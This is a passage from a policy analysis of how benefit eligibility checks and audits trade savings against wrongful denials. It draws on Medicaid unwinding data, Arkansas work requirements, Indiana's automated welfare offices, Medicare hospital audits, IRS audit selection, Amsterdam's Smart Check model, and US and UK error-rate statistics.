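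The share of removals that were procedural can mislead on its own, just as an overturn rate can. In North Carolina, 85 percent of removals were procedural, far above the national share, but the state removed only 13 percent of the people it checked. Procedural removals therefore affected about 11 of every 100 people checked there, compared with about 21 nationally. Maine removed the smallest share of any state, 8 percent, partly because it paused procedural removals for a year.

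The counts generally record the first outcome of a check, so most states' figures include people whose coverage the state later restored. Some people also appear twice because their next annual check came due in the same period.

### How many people came back

People removed from Medicaid while still eligible can re-enroll, so researchers have counted returns. GAO reports CMS's figure for the unwinding. Cliff, Sinha and Cross (2026) studied young adults, and HealthPayerIntelligence's *50% of MN Adults Were Uninsured Following Medicaid Disenrollment* covers a Minnesota study from before the unwinding. The University of Michigan Institute for Health Policy Innovation's *Medicaid unwinding's effects on dual-eligible individuals, mapped* follows people who had both Medicare and Medicaid.

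| Group | Time allowed for return | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone removed from full coverage, April to December 2023 | 3 to 12 months | 14% |
| Young adults with certain medical conditions | 12 months | 38% |
| Other young adults | 12 months | 29% |
| Minnesota adults | 12 months | 33% |
| Minnesota children | 12 months | 51% |
| People with Medicare and Medicaid | 6 months | under 33% |

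People who return to Medicaid may have been removed correctly. A waiter whose hours rose in spring and fell in autumn, for example, might have been ineligible in between. A correct removal is less likely the sooner the person returns.

The last row shows why it is also unsafe to infer from a low return rate that the people removed no longer qualified. It covers older and disabled people on low, mostly fixed incomes that rarely rise enough to disqualify them. Nearly one in seven lost all Medicaid coverage for at least a month, and most of those were still without it six months later. If most of them still qualified, the low return rate would mean that they couldn't re-enroll or hadn't noticed that they had lost coverage.

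*US Coverage Changes During Medicaid Unwinding in 2023* (McIntyre, Morein and colleagues, 2025) found that in the typical state, removals in the first year equaled 26.6 percent of earlier enrollment, but enrollment fell by only 14 percent. Monthly applications rose 29 percent above their level during the pause, and by more in states with many procedural removals (33 percent) than in states with few (25 percent). One would expect this pattern if eligible people were losing coverage and reapplying. It is only a rough check, though, because applications had been unusually low during the pause, when hardly anyone lost coverage. Even after the rise, they remained about 9 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

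### What surveys add

State records don't show what happened to people who never re-enrolled in Medicaid, so researchers have asked them. *Coverage and Access Changes During Medicaid Unwinding* surveyed low-income households in four southern states in late 2023. One in eight people who had been on Medicaid were no longer enrolled, and nearly half of the adults among them were uninsured.

The Hill's *Nearly one-quarter of adults booted from Medicaid are still uninsured, survey finds* describes a national KFF survey of about 1,200 adults who had been enrolled before the unwinding. Seven in ten of those who lost Medicaid became uninsured at first, and nearly a quarter were still uninsured when KFF surveyed them. Only about 240 respondents had lost coverage, so these shares could be off by several points. The more telling figure comes from the states with the broadest eligibility, where 6 percent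 of earlier enrollees with household incomes under $20,000 were uninsured, even though most people that poor should still have qualified.

People often don't know whether they have Medicaid, and someone who never knew they were enrolled can't report losing coverage. This weakens all such surveys. McIntyre and colleagues compared state records with a large federal survey for early 2023. The records showed 54.6 percent of American children enrolled in Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program, while families reported this coverage for only 36.2 percent.

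### Arkansas and the 80-hour rule

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, or to show that they were exempt. At first they could report only through a website. Anyone who missed three months in a calendar year lost coverage for the rest of that year. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the rule in March 2019.

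Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states for a 2019 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They estimated that more than 95 percent of the people targeted by Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement already met it or should have been exempt. A third had heard nothing about it.

Most of the removals were probably wrong. Even if the rule covered as many as 100,000 people, and 5 percent of them neither worked enough nor had an exemption, only 5,000 people should have lost coverage. At least 13,000 of the 18,000 who lost it should therefore have kept it. The estimate relies on people's own accounts of their work and health, but the survey would have to be badly wrong for most of the removals to have been correct.

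The survey found no rise in employment, although supporters of the rule had suggested that many people left Medicaid because they had found jobs. The uninsured share of the age group under the rule rose from 10.5 percent to 14.5 percent. Arkansas still spent less on Medicaid for the people who left.

### Two federal savings claims

In July 2025 CMS announced that 2.8 million people might be enrolled twice. In an average month of 2024, it counted 1.2 million people on Medicaid in more than one state and 1.6 million who had both Medicaid and a subsidized private plan from the insurance marketplaces. CMS said ending the duplication could save about $14 billion a year.

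There is good evidence that some of this money is real. The health department's inspector general found that states paid plans about $117 million in August 2020 for people who were also enrolled in another state. The *Wall Street Journal* put such payments at $4.3 billion or more over the three years to 2021. Both figures work out to about $1.4 billion a year. They cover years when states could hardly remove anyone, and they leave out marketplace plans, so they cannot be used to confirm or contradict the $14 billion figure.

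A match between two enrollment lists often means that one of the two payments is improper, but somebody has to work out which. If a family moved from Ohio to Texas, Ohio should stop paying. If both states send letters to the family's old address and end coverage when nobody answers, the government saves twice as much as it should. A person enrolled in both Medicaid and a marketplace plan may be entitled to Medicaid but not to the marketplace subsidy, in which case ending Medicaid would be the wrong correction. States would have to report how many matches they had confirmed and which enrollment they had ended before CMS's total could count as adjusted savings.

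In August 2025 CMS began sending states lists of enrollees whose citizenship or immigration status federal databases couldn't confirm, and asked the states to check again. Officials told KFF Health News that Ohio had checked about 65,000 people and found about 260 who should lose coverage, while Texas had checked about 28,000 and removed 77. In both states, more than 99 percent of the flags had not led to a removal. That is unsurprising, since states already verify status when people apply, and an unconfirmed record often means only that a file is out of date. Some of the people who lost coverage may have lost it only because they didn't answer a letter.

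Tutor (2026), in *4,300 refugees, asylum seekers cut from TennCare*, reports that Tennessee began removing about 4,300 lawfully present immigrants from its Medicaid program on October 1, 2026, because of a new federal law. Most had presumably qualified until then. Spending on them falls because Congress narrowed eligibility, so the savings shouldn't count as a success for any system that detects errors.

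### The supporters' case

Supporters of stricter checks can cite other evidence besides duplicate payments. At least 3.5 million people moved from Medicaid to marketplace plans during the unwinding, and others got insurance through work. Over half of the 19-to-23-year-olds enrolled under the rules for children lost full coverage, and CMS thinks many had outgrown a category with a higher income limit. Enrollment in October 2024 was still about 10 percent higher than before the pandemic. McIntyre and colleagues note that federal estimates of the uninsured rate had not shown the mass loss of coverage that the removal figures suggest.

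All this is good evidence that many removals were correct. It is also consistent with several million wrongful removals, because ineligible people and eligible people who missed a letter are removed in the same way.

### The work requirements due in January 2027

The 2025 budget law makes a version of the Arkansas rule national. By January 1, 2027, states must require many adults under 65 to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service. Those exempt include people who are medically frail or have a child aged 13 or younger. Mississippi Free Press' *States shaped who stayed on Medicaid after COVID* reports that states must also check many adults' eligibility every six months instead of every year.

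The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expects the work requirement to reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $326 billion over ten years, the largest Medicaid saving in the law. It also expects the requirement to leave about 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034. In 2023 CBO had concluded that a similar proposal would not change how much people on Medicaid work. The savings therefore come from people leaving the program, whether or not they find jobs.

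The 5.3 million includes both people who won't meet the requirement and people who will meet it but lose coverage over the paperwork, a distinction that doesn't matter for the budget.

The new law improves on the Arkansas rule by requiring states to check data they already have, such as payroll records, before asking people for proof. That should spare most people with regular wages from reporting anything. It will be less help to a house cleaner paid in cash, a student, or someone who cares for a disabled parent. A person too ill to work may need a doctor's record that the state doesn't have.

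The states' earlier software projects are a reason for caution about January. Tennessee began buying TEDS in 2012 and needed it by January 2014, but launched it in 2019. Its staff were still working around missing disability markers in 2020. States have had about 18 months since the 2025 law passed, and in March 2025 some had not finished the checks left over from the pandemic. Thirty states ran faulty household checks in 2023 under an existing rule, and they must now add tests of hours worked and medical frailty to the same systems. The health secretary can give states that show a good-faith effort until the end of 2028.

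Enrollment was also falling before the rule took effect. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New state by state Medicaid and CHIP tracker shows declining enrollment* (2026) tracks enrollment from January 2025. If a state attributes every departure after January 2027 to the work requirement, its count will include people who would have left anyway and people who worked their 80 hours but couldn't prove it.

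## Experiments and comparison groups: savings and harm measured together

When Medicaid spending falls after eligibility checks, some of the people who left the program would have left anyway. To isolate the effect of the checks, researchers need a comparison group of similar people, counties or hospitals that the checks reached later, less heavily or not at all. If they can also see what happened to valid claimants, they can estimate the savings and the harm from the same change.

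### Biometric checks on food rations in Jharkhand

India's largest social protection program supplies subsidized food through local ration shops. Some of the food never reaches the households entitled to it because dealers can record false sales and sell the grain elsewhere, a loss economists call leakage. To reduce leakage, the state of Jharkhand began requiring recipients to prove their identity through Aadhaar, India's national ID system, using biometrics such as fingerprints.

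*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examined identity checks in a state's welfare program that distributed grain through shops. The checks started in randomly chosen areas, so areas with and without them should have been alike in other respects. Later the state began reconciling stocks. It used recorded sales to work out how much grain a shop should still have, and sent the shop less the next month. The paper found that corruption fell during the reforms, but 1.5 million to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

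The evidence that corruption fell is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Jean Drèze and co-authors objected that summaries of the research gave the impression that an experiment had shown leakage falling after the biometric checks began, when it had produced no such evidence. The evidence on reconciliation comes from a natural experiment, in which researchers study a change they didn't assign at random, so other things may have changed in the same months and affected the result.

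Reconciliation can reduce leakage and hurt recipients at once. In a hypothetical example, a shop serves 100 households entitled to 10 kilograms each, so the state sends it 1,000 kilograms a month. Twenty households fail the fingerprint scan, and the dealer illegally sells their 200 kilograms. The machine records sales of only 800 kilograms, so the state assumes that the shop still has 200 in stock and sends 800 the next month. The state has saved 200 kilograms, and the dealer has nothing left to steal. But if the 20 households now pass the scan, the shop has only 800 kilograms for households entitled to 1,000.

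The count of 1.5 million to 2 million people also gives little information about the size of each loss, because a household that missed one month's food counts the same as one that missed a year's. Comparing the harm with the savings would require adding up the missing rations in kilograms or rupees.

### Indiana's automated welfare offices

In November 2006 Indiana's governor announced a ten-year, $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies led by IBM to run eligibility for Medicaid, food assistance and cash welfare, The Nation reported. Online forms and call centers replaced local caseworkers. The new system reached two-thirds of the state's counties, which had 48 percent of the state's caseload, before performance problems halted it in 2009.

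Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared changes in enrollment between counties that had the new system and counties the unfinished rollout had not reached. They followed nearly 3 million recipients through state records linked to tax data. If food assistance enrollment rose 10 percent in counties without the system and fell 5 percent in counties with it, for example, the estimated effect would be a drop of about 15 percent. This method works only if enrollment in both groups would have moved in parallel without the new system, and Wu and Meyer checked that it had done so before the rollout.

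One year after automation, enrollment was 15 percent lower in SNAP (the food program), 24 percent lower in TANF (cash assistance for families with children) and 4 percent lower in Medicaid. The number of people joining fell by similar proportions in all three programs. The number leaving rose most in TANF and least in Medicaid, a difference Wu and Meyer attribute mainly to how hard each program makes it to renew. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists the burdens, including a zero-tolerance policy for errors, a requirement to resubmit all eligibility documents, and long waits on the phone.

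A budget office would see much of this as averted spending. Whether that money was waste depends on who stopped receiving it.

Economists have long disagreed about whom paperwork keeps out of benefit programs. One theory holds that it keeps out people who need help least, since they have better uses for their time. Another holds that it keeps out the neediest, who may find forms hardest to manage. Wu and Meyer found both effects at different stages. People deterred from applying were less needy than average, while those lost at renewal had lower earlier incomes, less education, more disability and higher benefits per person. The two effects would partly offset each other in an overall average.

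The loss of people at renewal is the stronger evidence of wrongful denial, because someone with a disability and very little income is unlikely to have risen above the income limit in a year. The less needy people who never applied are harder to classify, since many may still have qualified.

Four years after Indiana disbanded the system, Medicaid enrollment in the affected counties was still 2 percent lower than in the others. Texas had stopped a similar project earlier, canceling its contract with Accenture in 2007 after a trial in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases in the children's health insurance program.

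Wu and Meyer measured enrollment and need, not whether each decision was correct, so their results can't show how much fraud or error the new system stopped. The results also cover one state during a deep recession, when unusually many people needed help, which added to the call centers' workload.

### Medicare's audits of hospital stays

The best evidence that a savings figure can reflect real waste comes from Medicare's recovery audits, even though Medicare pays the contractors who run them a share of what they recover. Shi used records of 4.5 million audits of hospital stays to measure what the audits saved, what they cost hospitals and whether they harmed patients.

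Medicare had reason to suspect waste because it pays hospitals a fixed price per stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment and generally not on the length of the stay. This made stays of up to two days very profitable, with a ratio of payment to cost twice that of longer stays. In 2011 Medicare let the contractors start reclaiming payments for unnecessary stays. The total reclaimed from hospitals rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012.

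In 95 percent of these audits, a person decided whether the claim was improper. After the contractor's software flagged a claim, a nurse or medical coder asked the hospital for the records and read them. In 2011, reviewers accepted the claim in 57 percent of these manual reviews, found an overpayment in 37 percent and found an underpayment in 6 percent. For the accepted claims, the hospital had to send records but kept its money, and nobody counted the flag as a saving.

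#### Hospitals on either side of a border

Contractors choose the claims most likely to contain errors, so comparing audited hospitals with the rest would be misleading. Shi instead compared nearby hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between audit regions. Four companies each covered one region of the country, and some audited far more than others. Hospitals within 100 miles of each other could therefore face very different audit rates just because a border ran between them. For example, contractors audited 1.44 percent of admissions at one Oklahoma hospital and an average of 5.42 percent at its neighbors across the border in Kansas.

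A contractor might still single out a hospital that was already changing, so Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in the same state, which reflects how aggressive the contractor is rather than how that hospital behaves. Before 2011, admissions at heavily and lightly audited neighbors had followed similar trends.

Where the 2011 audit rate was one percentage point higher, hospitals admitted 1.1 percent fewer Medicare patients that year and 1.9 percent fewer by 2012. Their Medicare revenue from hospital stays was 1.0 percent lower in 2011 and 2.8 percent lower by 2013. Admissions stayed down even after Medicare scaled back the audits.

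Shi attributes 89 percent of the savings to admissions that hospitals no longer made and 11 percent to reclaimed payments. Medicare officials had judged the program's cost-effectiveness by the reclaimed payments alone, so they greatly understated its savings.

Extending the results to all hospitals gives savings of $9.28 billion from 2011 to 2015, but this requires strong assumptions, since hospitals near the borders are smaller and more rural than average. The size of the deterrent effect may also differ in other programs, so an agency would have no firm basis for applying Shi's ratio to a welfare program. Shi found about eight dollars of deterred spending for each dollar reclaimed, but cites research that found seven dollars deterred for each dollar of settlements in whistleblower lawsuits over public money, and only 42 cents for each dollar of adjustment in tax audits.

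#### The bill for hospitals

Hospitals' administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent for each extra percentage point of auditing, but only for about a year. Hospitals spent some of the money on software that checks a patient's electronic record against the insurer's rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit the patient. In 2012 they were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be installing or upgrading this software for each extra percentage point of auditing.

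Over five years, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Medicare itself spent about $34 to $42, based on its return of $24 to $29 per dollar. Subtracting both costs leaves roughly $740 to $790 of each $1,000. This calculation assumes that patients needed none of the deterred admissions, which Shi had to test separately.

#### The midnight test

Hospitals that admit fewer people end up with sicker patients, so comparing patients across hospitals would be misleading. Shi instead used a rule that Medicare introduced in 2013. It barred contractors from questioning whether a stay was necessary if the patient's time in the hospital, counted from arrival in the emergency department, crossed two midnights.

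Suppose two equally ill patients go home on Wednesday morning. One arrived at 11:30 on Monday night and stayed past two midnights, so the contractor can't question the stay. The other arrived an hour later and stayed past only one, so the hospital risks an audit.

Shi compared patients who reached Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after it, both before and after the new rule began. Hospitals could have cheated by recording earlier arrival times, but the share of patients arriving just before midnight didn't rise. Under the rule, hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who came after midnight. The drop was largest for moderately ill patients, whose chance of admission fell by up to 25 percent. Yet these patients were no more likely than before to return to any Florida hospital within 30 days. The hospitals that cut admissions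 were mainly those that already had the checking software, which suggests that it helped doctors identify patients who could safely go without a stay.

This is good evidence that the deterred stays were mostly of low value. But the data don't include deaths outside the hospital, and return visits are a crude measure of health that would miss someone who spent two weeks in pain at home. The test also uses only Florida, the one state whose public data gave the hour of arrival for both admitted and discharged patients. It covers patients on the edge of admission at the audit rates of those years, so much heavier auditing might have deterred stays that patients needed.

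### Which tax returns to audit

Shi had to infer from patients' later visits whether an admission was necessary. Tax researchers can get closer to the truth with the IRS's random audits, which Henderson and colleagues used to test rules for choosing whom to audit.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record race or use it to choose returns. The researchers couldn't observe race either, so they calculated lower and upper limits on the difference.

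Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a supplement to low-paid workers' earnings that the government pays even to those who owe no income tax. Using the study's 2014 data, Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21 percent of the claims for the credit but faced 43 percent of the audits of claimants. Their audit rate was therefore about 2.8 times that of other claimants.

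Elzayn and colleagues attribute the racial disparity in audits of credit claimants largely to the IRS's choice to prioritize overclaimed refundable credits over other kinds of underpayment. If the IRS instead looked for the largest total underpayment, while auditing the same number of credit claimants, a smaller share of the people audited would be Black. Examiners would spend more time on business income and deductions and less on whether a child qualified as a dependent. Each audit would cost more, but together the audits would find more unpaid tax.

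Two invented returns, both claiming the credit, show why the objective matters. One is from a warehouse worker who lists a nephew as a dependent, and the other is from a self-employed painter who reports a small profit.

| | Warehouse worker | Painter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return is wrong | 50% | 40% |
| Unpaid tax if it is wrong | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected unpaid tax | $1,500 | $2,400 |
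| Cost of the audit | $200 | $800 |

A model that ranks returns by the chance of an error ranks the warehouse worker's return higher, while one that ranks them by expected dollars puts the painter's first. In 100 audits of returns like the warehouse worker's, the IRS would find $150,000 and audit 50 honest people, compared with $240,000 and 60 honest people in 100 audits of returns like the painter's.

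With a fixed budget, the order reverses. For $80,000 the IRS can audit 400 warehouse workers and find $600,000, or 100 painters and find $240,000. An agency that reports dollars found per dollar spent would choose the warehouse workers, and 200 honest workers would have to prove their claims. Auditing the painters would put 60 honest people through the same process. "Maximize dollars" can mean at least two different policies, and the one that finds more per dollar spent puts more of the burden on people with simple tax returns and low wages.

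Budgets may help explain the actual pattern. ITEP (2023), a tax policy research group, reports that 70 percent of IRS audits take place by mail and half involve people who claim the credit. It also reports that the number of revenue agents, who can examine complicated returns, had fallen by 40 percent. An agency short of revenue agents can't simply switch to auditing business income, whatever a simulation shows. The simulation also can't show how taxpayers would respond to a new rule. If painters learned that the IRS was looking at them more closely, some might report more income and others might hide it better.

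### Amsterdam's welfare-screening pilot

Amsterdam tested its model on live welfare applications before committing to it. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they may delay payments.

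The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. Internal documents projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection. Staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

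#### A trial without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, and the results had no effect on the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes this trial and gives the original model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality:

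| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong-flag share | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right than flags on Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong were also much more likely to be flagged. The city chose to equalize the share of each group wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Data scientists then reweighted the past cases in the training data, and most of the gap by nationality disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

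#### What happened with live applications

The city announced in advance that the model was better than staff at judging which applications deserved investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, still includes that claim and lists the model as out of use.

In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Its flags led to more investigations than caseworkers' flags did and were about as likely to be right. The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

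Accounts differ on how directly the model was compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications at the same time. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same cases. According to the register, an employee checked each application the model had flagged, which may be the human review in the first account. If so, the model was compared with the caseworkers' earlier record on different applicants. Randomly splitting applications between the model and the caseworkers would have allowed a more reliable comparison.

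The training data probably explain the extra flags. More than half of the past cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the wider population. In the earlier results the model caught about 44 percent of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 26 percent of the rest. If it did the same with 1,000 applications, 70 of which deserved investigation, it would catch about 31 of them and wrongly flag about 241 others, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but would not obviously have fixed the reversed bias, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain.

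The labels were also doubtful. The city admitted that staff used judgment in deciding what was worth investigating, so a "correct" flag means an employee agreed with the model, not that the applicant was ineligible.

#### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a model that showed such bias. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. Together that is about a fifth of one year's projected savings, a modest amount to spend to learn that the projection was wrong.

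Wrongful investigations continued after the pilot ended. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own tests had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that the old process had biases too. Officials had at least measured the caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do before they replace people with a model. They have promised a report on human bias but have postponed it several times.

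### Why the hospital audits did less harm

Spending fell in Medicare partly because hospitals stopped admitting some patients, and in Indiana partly because some families stopped applying. An agency would record both as deterrence, but most of the avoided hospital stays were unnecessary, while many of the families who stopped applying probably qualified. Measuring deterrence, as Shi did, therefore isn't enough unless someone also finds out what the deterred people went without.

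One reason for the difference is that a hospital can absorb a denial. At the program's peak, the contractors reclaimed about $1 million a year from the average hospital, or 3 percent of its Medicare revenue from hospital stays. The patients had already been treated. In Indiana, a family that lost food assistance lost all of it at once. In Jharkhand, a household that failed the identity check could go home without its grain.

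Hospitals also responded to audits by buying software that helped doctors judge who needed a bed, so the audits mainly discouraged the least useful admissions. The burdens in Indiana instead sorted people at renewal by whether they could produce documents and wait on hold. A disabled person with no income may be worse at this than someone who hardly needs the benefit.

It also matters when a human reviews the case. A Medicare reviewer read the file before the contractor demanded money, and 57 percent of manual reviews ended without a demand. In Indiana, claimants first had to resubmit their documents, and they could lose the benefit over a single mistake. In Amsterdam, a flagged application went through several employees before it could be refused, so a wrong flag usually led to an investigation and perhaps a delay, not an automatic denial. But this check didn't make the flags more accurate,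 and more applicants had to go through it.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers defined harm. Shi looked for harm to patients and treated hospitals' lost revenue as savings, unless it was a compliance cost. In the welfare studies, the people who lost money were the ones the program was meant to help, so their losses counted as harm. A hospital that lost payment for a stay its patient needed would have a grievance much like that of a family wrongly removed from SNAP, but the midnight test was not designed to detect such cases.

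The programs differ in all these ways at once, so the five studies can't show how much each difference contributes. An agency could learn more by randomly assigning flagged claims to two procedures, one in which a reviewer reads the file before any payment stops and one in which payment stops until the claimant replies. If the second procedure saved more money, independent reviewers could re-examine the denials in both groups to see whether the extra savings came from improper claims or from eligible people who hadn't answered a letter.

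## Routine error statistics that count wrongful denials

An agency can measure its wrongful denials without an experiment or a lawsuit by rechecking a random sample of refusals every month and publishing the share that were wrong. Several large programs do this. But when governments tie money to an error rate, they usually choose one that covers only payments, as the United States did with cash welfare in the 1970s.

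### Quality control in cash welfare

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which states ran with federal help, was for decades the main US cash welfare program. For quality control, reviewers drew a random sample of families on the rolls and checked whether each was eligible and received the right amount. GAO's *Managing Welfare* (1986) dates the comprehensive version of this system to 1973. Comprehensive systems for Medicaid and food stamps (now SNAP) followed in 1978.

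In 1973 the federal welfare department threatened to withhold money from states whose error rates exceeded set limits. According to a GAO review, *Management of the AFDC Program*, courts found the limits arbitrary and the department revoked the penalty. From 1981 states again risked losing federal funds if their excess payments were too high, but wrongly refusing a family did not add to a state's excess payments.

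In a 1983 article, *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy*, the political scientists Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky argued that this one-sided pressure had restricted welfare without any change in the law. Local offices protected themselves by demanding more proof, and eligible families who couldn't supply it went without benefits. Brodkin developed the criticism in a 1986 book, *The False Promise of Administrative Reform*. Anna Lou Dehavenon, in *Charles Dickens Meets Franz Kafka*, later listed quality control among the causes of "churning" in New York City, the practice of closing cases for administrative reasons and then reopening them.

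The defense was that errors fell, and GAO found that by 1984 the rates in all three programs had dropped to nearly half their original level. It had also found that the early threat of penalties encouraged states to set up error-reduction programs, although officials had overstated the savings by using invalid projections and ignoring the cost of corrective work.

An error rate can fall because a state removes ineligible families or because it refuses eligible families along with them. Suppose a state pays 1,000 families the same amount. The paperwork is simple for 900 of them, and 36 of those are ineligible. The other 100 have irregular work or no lease, and 40 of those are ineligible. The error rate is 7.6 percent. If the state investigates the 100 properly and removes the 40, the rate falls to 3.75 percent. If it refuses all 100, the rate falls to 4 percent and 60 eligible families lose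 their payments. The state would have to review a sample of the refusals to tell the two cases apart.

### What programs sample now

Three of the seven statistics below come from samples of refusals. None of those three carries a set financial penalty when the rate is high.

| Statistic | What reviewers sample | Latest result | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, denied claims | Formal denials | Separate rates by state and type of denial | Federal monitoring |
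| Medicaid, negative cases | People denied or removed | Separate results by state | State corrections |
| SNAP, case and procedural error rate | Refusals and terminations | 43.81% (fiscal 2024) | No money |
| SNAP, payment error rate | Households receiving benefits | 10.62% (fiscal 2025) | Up to 15% of benefit costs |
| Medicaid, payment error rate | Payments | 6.12% (fiscal 2025) | Federal funds above a 3% limit |
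| UK, official-error underpayments | Benefit claims in payment | £1.2bn (2025–26) | Auditor's opinion on the accounts |
| UK, unfulfilled eligibility | Benefit claims in payment | £3.7bn (2025–26) | Nothing since 2024–25 |

### Unemployment insurance

States check unemployment payments and denials through a program called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, which samples individual weeks of paid benefits and formal decisions that a worker was ineligible. *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, which describes the sampling, divides the denials into three groups. Monetary denials concern whether the worker had earned enough to qualify. Separation denials concern how the job ended, for example whether the worker quit. Nonseparation denials concern continuing eligibility, such as whether the worker was available for work.

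State investigators then re-examine each sampled decision. *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the workers' rights campaign group NELP, explains how advocates can use the results to find which kinds of denial go wrong in their state and where in the process.

A Department of Labor notice from December 2025 illustrates the report with figures for a placeholder, "State ZZ":

| Type of denial | Denials in the year | Cases reviewed | Improper |
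|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 24,304 | 128 | 11.55% (± 5.95) |
| Separation | 29,674 | 131 | 0.76% (± 1.48) |
| Nonseparation | 63,255 | 132 | 11.78% (± 5.92) |

If these were a real state's results, its 391 reviews would imply that about 10,500 of 117,000 denials, or 9 percent, were wrongful. The margins of error are wide, but far narrower than the ranges that can be estimated from appeal records.

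The program's headline figure, the improper payment rate, excludes these results. The Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* defines the rate as overpayments plus underpayments. If a worker is owed $300 and receives $250, the $50 shortfall counts as an underpayment, but nothing is counted if the worker's claim is wrongly denied.

### Medicaid's two kinds of review

The Federal Register's *Medicaid Program and Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP)* (2010) explains that Medicaid law measures "erroneous excess payments" as a share of spending. The health secretary may withhold federal money from a state whose share is above 3 percent.

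The main payment error rate leaves out everyone whom a state wrongly turned away or removed. It divides dollars paid in error by all dollars paid, and a person without coverage adds nothing to either total. The federal definition of an eligibility error, which CustomsMobile reprints, does cover improper terminations.

The same definition can also count a payment to an eligible person as an error if the state can't show that it checked the person's income or if it did the renewal late. A state that wants a low payment error rate therefore has a reason to end coverage when a document is missing. Most people who lost Medicaid during the unwinding lost it this way.

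The program that produced the payment rate once reviewed denials too. In a state's first year, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required it to sample 504 active cases and 204 negative cases, meaning people the state had denied or removed. If one in ten of those denials and removals were wrong, a sample of 204 would typically give an estimate between about 6 and 14 percent.

States now review negative cases in separate pilots during the two years between their turns in the payment review. According to eCFR's *Review procedures*, the reviewers must be functionally and physically separate from the staff who decide eligibility. That is a stronger guarantee of independence than most agencies in the earlier sections had. Under the same rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Review procedures*, reviewers judge each denial by the state's own documented policies, so they could miss an error written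 into those policies.

Each state follows its own approved plan, which makes it hard to combine the results into a national rate or compare states.

### Underpayment in the UK

DWP, the British benefits department, has a specialist team check a sample of benefit claims for accuracy. Staff measure five or six benefits each year and usually reuse an earlier rate for the others, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. DWP's *Background information and methodology note* (2026) estimates that benefits the department has never reviewed make up about 2 percent of spending.

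The department estimated that it overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2 percent of benefit spending (O'Donnell, 2026). It divides money that claimants should have received but didn't into two categories. Losses caused by officials' mistakes are underpayments, which totaled £1.2 billion (National Audit Office, 2026). Losses caused by claimants' mistakes, such as not mentioning a disability that would have raised the award, are "unfulfilled eligibility", which came to £3.7 billion.

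Until 2024, DWP's main fraud and error release covered underpayments caused by both officials' and claimants' mistakes. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) covers only those caused by officials, and a separate publication covers those caused by claimants. The two kinds total £4.9 billion, about half the amount overpaid, but the main release includes only £1.2 billion of that.

The change also affected the audit. The auditor qualifies his opinion on the department's accounts when too much spending departs from what Parliament authorized, and by 2024–25 he had done so for 37 years running. That year the National Audit Office (2025) removed unfulfilled eligibility from the qualification, reasoning that claimants are not legally entitled to the extra money because the department never received the facts that would have justified it.

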